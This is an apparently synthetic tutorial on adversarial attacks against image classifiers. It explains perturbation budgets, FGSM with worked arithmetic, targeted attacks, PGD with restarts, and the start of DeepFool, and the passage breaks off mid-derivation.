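# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how small perturbations cause errors and how students can measure them

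## Image classifiers, their gradients and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial attack alters a picture slightly so that an accurate classifier returns the wrong label, although a person would still label it correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the array of changes that the attacker adds to the original is called the perturbation. Computer scientists were fooling spam filters in a similar way by 2004, and in 2013 they found that neural networks for images had the same weakness.

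### Images as numbers

A digital image is an array of brightness values. A greyscale image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, uses a photograph of this size as its example.

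Most programs that train classifiers first divide each pixel value by 255, which puts the values between 0 and 1. Many then shift and stretch the values. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, Inkawhich (2018) subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel value and divides the result by 0.3081 before the network receives the image. A change of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale then becomes about 0.32, so readers need to know the scale to interpret the size of a perturbation.

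Researchers in this field regularly use three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs, best known for a competition with 1,000 classes. The neural network AlexNet won that competition in 2012, which set off the current enthusiasm for deep learning.

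### From pixels to a loss

A classifier turns an image's pixels into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. For CIFAR-10, that takes ten rows of 3,072 weights. A neural network stacks layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers.

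The scores can be any numbers, including negative ones, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an example from Stanford CS231n, a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly picks the second class.

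Training needs a single number for how bad that answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class:

loss = −log(probability of the true class)

Here the loss is −log(0.13) = 2.04. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log(10), about 2.3. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches 0.

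### Two gradients of the same loss

A gradient is a list of derivatives. For each number that one could adjust, it gives how fast the loss rises when that number goes up a little. Training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step the other way, so that the loss falls, over and over for thousands of images. The images never change. An attack swaps the roles: the weights stay as they are, and the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, known as the input gradient, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write both as optimisation problems. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation, they are:

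training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ, from a permitted set, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, so an attacker with a copy of the model needs no additional method to compute them.

Another toy example, from Stanford CS231n, is small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat score, which uses the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, is −96.8. The dog score, which uses the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, is 437.9, so softmax puts practically all the probability on "dog". If the true label is "cat", the loss is almost exactly the dog score minus the cat score. Its derivative with respect to each pixel is the dog weight minus the cat weight, which gives 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. An attacker would therefore make the mistake worse by brightening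 the first three pixels and darkening the fourth. A linear classifier's scores respond to each pixel in the same way for every picture, but a neural network's response varies, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient for each picture.

### How small is small

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Each attack therefore has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the maximum size of the perturbation, and a norm, which is the rule for measuring that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

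‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by that full amount, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could therefore make this faint change across the whole image, but could also change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 alone, which would exceed the L∞ budget.

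How large ε may be is partly a matter of judgement. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that storing images at eight bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. Researchers often use a much larger ε, on the grounds that people still read the picture correctly and so its true label has not changed. The same paper defends changes of a quarter of the full scale on MNIST, because its pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. Inkawhich found that changes to MNIST digits started to show at ε = 0.15 and were quite evident at 0.3, though the digits were still legible. The word "imperceptible", which is common in this literature, suits photographs much better than MNIST.

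Pixel norms are also used for convenience. Mądry and colleagues mention small rotations and shifts of the picture, which would not bother a person. These norms do not capture such changes, because moving the camera slightly can change every pixel at once.

Once a budget is set, two percentages describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Inkawhich's MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.73%. Attacked accuracy is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly under a named attack at a named budget. The same network's attacked accuracy was 90.59% under a one-step attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Results should name the attack because a better one may lower the figure at the same budget. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength,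 because the classifier with higher clean accuracy may lose accuracy faster.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "generic" and "specific" errors, because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or set of samples, but most tutorials use "targeted" and "untargeted".

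Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or a similar model that the attacker does have. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only an ordinary customer's access, and treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test. Biggio and Roli argue that "black-box" shouldn't be taken to mean that the attacker knows nothing. Someone attacking an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels, and usually knows what kind of images it classifies. A student with a practice model has its weights and so can run white-box attacks. CS 5434 Trustworthy AI's *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a university lecture, sets up the basic problem in this way, with a white-box attacker who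 has an L∞ budget and succeeds by causing any wrong label.

Criminals may not use gradients at all. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

All of these attacks happen after training. Security researchers call attacks on the inputs of a finished model evasion, and adversarial examples are one form of it. Adding bad images or false labels to the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

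### The discoveries of 2013

Biggio and Roli stress that the study of adversarial attacks began before researchers applied them to neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. The advance in 2013 was a general method in which the attacker writes the goal as a function and follows its gradient. NIST credits two groups with finding it independently.

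Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, approached adversarial attacks from the field of computer security. They first trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7. Starting from a 3, they changed the pixels step by step down the gradient of the classifier's score until it classified the digit as a 7. They wanted a confident mistake and did not try to hide the change. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about six per pixel on average, and the result still only weakly resembled a 7.

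Their more serious target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past the linear classifier. Small neural networks appeared harder to evade because their gradient was close to zero over wide regions, which kept the search from getting started on many files. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate-looking files, the networks became much easier to evade.

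Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what networks learn. One would expect an accurate network to be stable, so that moving an image a tiny distance leaves its label alone. To test this they took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they worked with an approximation:

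minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The researchers therefore searched over values of c as well, using L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients.

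"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small computed changes caused errors on every image tested, in every network studied. For AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two grey levels out of 255, and the network labelled a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after they were altered. Random noise doesn't have this effect. One MNIST network made no errors on training digits with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, but misread every digit after a computed change of average size 0.058. Accuracy was still 51% with random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable.

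Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, and that some fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. The perturbations were therefore not an accident of one training run. The researchers could not explain how a network that does so well on new images can fail on images practically identical to them. They could only guess that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to any point on a line.

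The search took a lot of computation, since every image needed its own optimisation. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes much less computation because it needs the input gradient only once.

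## The fast gradient sign method, step by step

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is a one-line formula. The attacker takes the input gradient g for an image x and its true label, and moves every pixel by the whole budget ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. An attacker using FGSM instead picks the size first, then looks for the most damaging perturbation of that size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a later paper on stronger attacks, points out that FGSM was designed for speed, so its perturbations are usually larger than they need to be.

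### Deriving the step

A network's loss is a complicated function of the pixels, but very close to any one image it is nearly linear. Write J(x) for the loss at image x, with the weights and the label fixed. For a small perturbation δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ = J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel and adds up the results. J(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε.

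The L∞ budget makes this easy, because it limits each pixel separately. Moving one pixel leaves just as much room for the others, so the attacker can deal with the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Both cases add ε|gᵢ| to the loss. If gᵢ is zero, the pixel makes no difference, and the usual convention that sign(0) = 0 leaves it alone. The whole solution is:

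δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted gain in loss = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Chan (2020) derives the same answer in the Purdue University lecture *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* using Hölder's inequality, which bounds g·δ by the largest |δᵢ| times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The FGSM step reaches this bound, so no other perturbation within the budget increases the linear approximation more.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a one-sentence derivation that describes the approximation as being around θ, the weights. This may confuse readers, because the weights are constant here and the approximation is around the image.

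The approximation error depends on ε. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after an FGSM step falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². When ε is small, halving it therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The proof doesn't specify how small ε must be, and the threshold varies from network to network.

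### From the formula to a program

A program that attacks one image goes through seven steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get its scores and probabilities (the forward pass).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the true label.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get the input gradient (the backward pass).
4. Replace each derivative by its sign.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
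6. Clip the result to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
7. Run the clipped image through the network again and compare the new label with the true one.

The last step matters because the first six don't guarantee a mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) say in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that none of the methods they test is guaranteed to fool the model. The attack requires one call to backpropagation, they write, so an ordinary computer can attack a whole test set.

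The pixel scale causes most of the confusion in steps 5 and 6. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses pixels from −1 to 1 and clips to that range, so its ε of 0.1 is 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 grey levels out of 255. Inkawhich feeds the network shifted and stretched pixels, so he has to convert the image back to the 0 to 1 scale before adding the step, then convert it again for step 7. The gradient needs no conversion because dividing every pixel by 0.3081 changes the size of the derivatives but not their signs, and FGSM uses only the signs.

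Some published code omits the clipping in step 6, including the FGSM function in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, which just returns ε times the signs. Some of the attacked digits then contain pixel values below 0 or above 1, which an image file can't store. This affects many pixels on MNIST because most of a digit's background is exactly 0, so any decrease there gives an invalid value.

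### Four pixels by hand

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is simple enough to attack with a pocket calculator. It computes one score, s = w·x + b, and converts it into the probability of class 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The classifier picks class 1 when the score is above 0, or equivalently when p is above 0.5. The example image has four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.95, 0.5, 0.98), and its true class is 1. The weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, 3), the constant is b = −2.2, and the budget is ε = 0.1.

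The forward pass gives s = 0.4 − 0.95 + 0.25 + 2.94 − 2.2 = 0.44, so p = 0.61. The classifier is correct by a small margin. Its loss is −log(0.61), or about 0.50.

For the backward pass, write the loss as log(1 + e^(−s)). Its derivative with respect to the score is −(1 − p) = −0.39, and the chain rule multiplies this by each pixel's weight to give the input gradient. The rest of the attack fits in a table:

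| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Derivative of loss | Step | Before clipping | After clipping | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 | −0.78 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −1 | +0.39 | +0.1 | 1.05 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3 | −1.18 | −0.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.30 |

The new image is x′ = (0.1, 1.0, 0.4, 0.88). Its score is 0.44 − 0.60 = −0.16, which lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.46 and flips the predicted label.

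Clipping weakened the attack slightly. The second pixel could rise by only 0.05, which lowered the score by 0.05 instead of the 0.10 a full step would have given. Without clipping, the score would have been −0.21 and the probability 0.45. The label flips with or without clipping at this ε, but at ε = 0.07 the unclipped step lowers the score by 0.455, just enough to flip the label, while the clipped step lowers it by 0.435 and leaves the image in class 1.

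With the same numbers, the linear approximation predicts a gain in loss of 0.1 × (0.78 + 0.39 + 0.20 + 1.18), or about 0.25. The unclipped step actually raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of about 0.31. The prediction is too low because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

### Why one step is enough for logistic regression

That prediction error does not weaken the attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that for logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact perturbation that does the most damage within the budget. When the true class is 1, the loss is curved but always rises as the score falls, so the image with the highest loss is the one with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum, so moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score as far as the budget allows. FGSM does this for any ε because the gradient is −(1 − p) times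 the weights, and 1 − p is always positive.

The result still holds after clipping, because each pixel moves as far as the budget and the valid range allow. In the four-pixel example, no perturbation with a budget of 0.1 can push the score below −0.16. For a logistic regression model, attacked accuracy under FGSM therefore equals worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For neural networks, attacked accuracy can be higher than worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that FGSM misses.

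Apart from clipping, the perturbation is also the same for every image of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong. Adding or subtracting one fixed pattern, the signs of the model's weights scaled by ε = 0.25, raised the error to 99%. They remark that a person would not readily see any connection between this pattern and 3s and 7s.

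The guarantee holds only for two classes. With ten, the input gradient combines ten rows of weights in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, so some of its signs can flip as the image changes. An attacker can still get an exact answer by testing each of the nine wrong classes separately. For each one, the attacker takes the step that most raises its score relative to the true class, then checks whether the label changes.

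### What the 2014 experiments found

In the best-known FGSM result, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. When given the pattern of signs alone, the network labelled it "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with only 8.2% confidence. The value 0.007 is on GoogLeNet's own pixel scale, where it corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two such steps.

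One photograph is no measure of how often an attack works. For that, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has error rates on several models, including these:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
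| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. These networks were among the best of their day and got about 1% of clean MNIST digits wrong, so almost all of the 89.4% error rate comes from the attack. Averaging the predictions of twelve of them, each with a different random start, barely helped. When the researchers computed the perturbation for only one of the twelve, the group still misclassified 87.9% of the digits. The generative model's error rose from 0.88% to 97.5%, even though it had learned what the digits look like as well as how to label them, which some researchers had hoped would protect it.

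The exception is the radial basis function network, whose confidence falls as an input gets further from a stored centre. It still made many mistakes, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A user could have avoided most of those mistakes by ignoring low-confidence answers. But such networks generalise poorly to new images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to build deeper versions, but every one that was resistant enough to the attack had a high error on its own training set.

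The two values of ε in the table are not directly comparable because they use different scales. The MNIST value is on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. The CIFAR-10 value applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range. It needs converting before it can be compared with a modern CIFAR-10 result at 8/255. Results also differ between networks at the same ε. At ε = 0.25, Inkawhich's small MNIST network labelled 32.54% of digits correctly, while the maxout network labelled 10.6% correctly.

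Two years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported large-scale results for photographs. The model attacked was Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet with a clean accuracy of about 78%. FGSM raised its error to between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels out of 255. The panda was therefore not an isolated case, although FGSM left roughly a third of the photographs correctly labelled.

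These models had no defence against attack. FGSM is weak by modern standards, according to *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023), but it is still highly effective against networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Measuring the budget in the L2 norm

An L2 budget limits the total change, so moving one pixel further leaves less for the others. The attacker now does best by spending most on the pixels with the largest derivatives. The solution is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

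δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

predicted gain in loss = ε · ‖g‖₂

Chan derives this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that g·δ is at most the product of the L2 norms of g and δ. Because the formula doesn't use the signs of the gradient's components, many researchers call this version the fast gradient method (FGM).

In the four-pixel example, the unclipped FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. An L2 step of the same length changes the pixels by −0.106, +0.053, −0.026 and −0.159 and lowers the score to about −0.31, compared with −0.16 for FGSM. It changes the fourth pixel most because that pixel has the largest weight, and this change exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.1.

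Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, show that both versions come from one formula. The p-norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, and for a budget ε in that norm the best linear step is:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the L2 step. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the step approaches FGSM, which uses only the signs of the derivatives. As p approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the single pixel with the largest derivative. FGSM is the only member of the family in which a tiny change to a derivative can switch a pixel's perturbation from −ε to +ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) points out that for finite p the step varies continuously even where the gradient is close to zero.

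L2 perturbations can be easier to interpret. Lyu and colleagues attacked ten MNIST digits with an L2 budget of 1, an average change of about 0.036 per pixel, and the results looked the same as the originals at first glance. They then made the perturbations ten times larger. The 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, the 3 grew into an 8, and the 6 lost one stroke and gained another to become a 5. The 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear. Ten digits and one network are too few to support a general rule, but the result shows that a gradient can contain recognisable strokes too faint to notice at the original size.

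### Aiming for a chosen label

For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the wanted label into the loss in place of the true one, and subtracts the step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(g_target), where g_target is the gradient of the loss for the wanted label

The sign changes because the attacker now wants to make the target label more likely by lowering its loss, rather than make the true label less likely by raising its loss. A student who changes the label but forgets the minus sign will push the image away from the target. Keeping the true label and subtracting is worse, because it makes the image easier to classify correctly.

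With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are identical, because making one class less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. They differ when there are many classes. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin and colleagues considered uninteresting. They instead targeted the class that the network rated least likely, which could make it mistake a dog for an aeroplane. An attacker can also pick the target at random.

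A single step towards a target class can work even when the starting image is random noise. In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over the ten classes, the network classified the result as the chosen class 75.3% of the time. The success rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% for aeroplanes.

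### Where one step fails

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to approximate the loss across the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues identify this as the method's weakness and strongly discourage using FGSM to attack or defend networks. For example, if moving one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 5δ², the derivative at δ = 0 is 1. The linear approximation therefore predicts a gain of 0.1 for a step of 0.1, but the real gain is 0.05, which is the largest possible. At a step of 0.2 the gain is back to 0, and at 0.3 the loss is 0.15 lower than for the original image.

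The linear approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss. The next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, includes it through H, the matrix of second derivatives. This term quadruples when ε doubles, while the linear term only doubles, so curvature matters more at larger ε. The term also includes interactions between pixels. Changing one pixel can change the sign of another's derivative, and FGSM can't account for this. Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can go up or down, and FGSM tries only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

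Goodfellow and colleagues had some evidence that the loss is close to linear along the FGSM direction. They moved an image of a 4 along that direction and plotted the ten class scores of a maxout network. The scores followed straight lines with a few bends, and the predicted label stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This explains why the step works so often, but the plot covers only one image, and nearly linear scores in one direction do not rule out a much worse perturbation in another.

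The ImageNet results show overshooting. Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely class and measured how often Inception v3 still gave the true label. Accuracy was 30.8% at a budget of 2 grey levels, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. Every perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16, so the increase must come from the attack, which always takes the longest step it can. An attacker can avoid some of these failures by trying shorter steps in the same direction and keeping any that works.

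At very large budgets, accuracy falls again. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports that accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 grey levels, then fell almost to zero at 128. At that level, the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people too, so they no longer count as adversarial examples.

FGSM can fail in a different way when the model is very confident. The input gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, so it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. In exact arithmetic this would not affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, but computers round. Multiplying all the weights and the constant in the four-pixel example by 50 leaves the label of every possible image unchanged, but it raises the score of x to 22 and reduces 1 − p to about 0.0000000003. A program using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly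 1 and gets a gradient of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the attack appears to fail, even though the old adversarial example x′ still works, with a score of −8.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients do not help an attacker find them. The L2 version fails more visibly here because it divides zero by zero. A student who sees high accuracy under FGSM should check how many of the input gradients are exactly zero before concluding that the model is robust.

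A simpler remedy for curvature and overshooting is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues compared this with FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16 grey levels. On one copy of Inception v3, the error rate was 65% with FGSM, 78% with repeated small steps, and 100% (to the nearest per cent) with repeated small steps towards the least likely class.

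## Attacks that take many steps

FGSM uses a single gradient, so it can overshoot when the loss is curved. Stronger attacks usually take several steps and compute a new gradient for each.

### Small steps within a fixed budget

The simplest attack of this kind is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2016. It repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

x₀ = x

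xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the input gradient at the current image xₜ, so every step needs a new forward and backward pass. Clipping keeps each pixel in the valid range and within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.1, it stays between 0.40 and 0.60 however many steps the attacker takes.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level per step. For a budget of ε grey levels, they used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This is enough for a pixel that keeps changing in one direction to reach the limit of its budget with a few steps left. On ImageNet photographs, the method caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 grey levels, but larger budgets did not increase the errors further.

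Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a classifier:

x₀ = x + random noise within the budget

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same clip as before. For an L2 budget, the attacker uses the L2 version of the step and shrinks the whole perturbation back to length ε whenever it grows longer. The word "descent" is confusing because the attacker wants the loss to rise, but raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

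### One pixel through three steps

Take a pixel with the value 0.50, a budget of ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.04. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ changes the loss as follows:

gain in loss = δ + 10δ² − 400δ³

slope = 1 + 20δ − 1200δ²

The slope at the original value is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel to 0.60. The gain there is −0.20, which means that the attack has made the classifier's answer better. PGD begins somewhere else in the budget, say at 0.47:

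| Step | Pixel before | Slope | After the step | After projection | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.68 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −6.28 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −13.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second step takes the pixel to 0.39, outside the budget, and the projection returns it to 0.40. The third step does the same. No other allowed value of this pixel gives a larger gain.

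The basic iterative method never reaches the higher peak. From the original value, it raises the pixel to 0.54, where the slope is −0.12, so it steps back to 0.50 and keeps alternating between the two. Its best gain is 0.03. With a smaller step size, it would still only settle on the low peak near 0.54.

The start matters because the loss dips just below the original value. PGD reaches 0.40 from any start below about 0.478, which is 39% of the allowed range. A single run therefore has a 39% chance of finding the worst value, and five runs have about a 92% chance of finding it at least once. This is why attackers use restarts, repeating the whole attack from new random points and counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. In a real image, thousands of pixels interact, so nobody can work out the odds in advance.

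The alternating pixel also shows why a program should keep the best image it has found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, notes that many of them return the last image instead.

### How many steps and restarts

The step size α and the number of steps have to suit each other. If their product is less than ε, a pixel that starts at its original value can't reach the edge of its allowed range. A pixel that starts at a random value may be as far as 2ε from one of the edges. If the step is very large, the attack jumps back and forth over peaks in the loss.

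For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2 grey levels with a budget of 8. More recent settings are similar. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps of ε/4 with five restarts, or 250 gradient evaluations per image.

Extra computation strengthens an attack, but by less and less. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps. Twenty runs of 100 steps each, or 2,000 gradient evaluations, lowered it to 89.3%. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

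They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from their own networks, and tests with AutoAttack later showed that the conjecture does not hold for every defended network.

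### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

An attack with a fixed budget ε either succeeds or fails on each image. Cinà and colleagues contrast this with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The size of that perturbation gives a distance for each image, so one run provides the attacked accuracy at every ε, which is the fraction of images whose distance is greater than ε.

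Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes has a score f(x) = w·x + b and changes its label where the score crosses zero. A perturbation r that just reaches this boundary must satisfy

w·r = −f(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖ · ‖r‖, with all norms here being L2 norms. The length of r is therefore at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A perturbation has exactly this length when it points along w:

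r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

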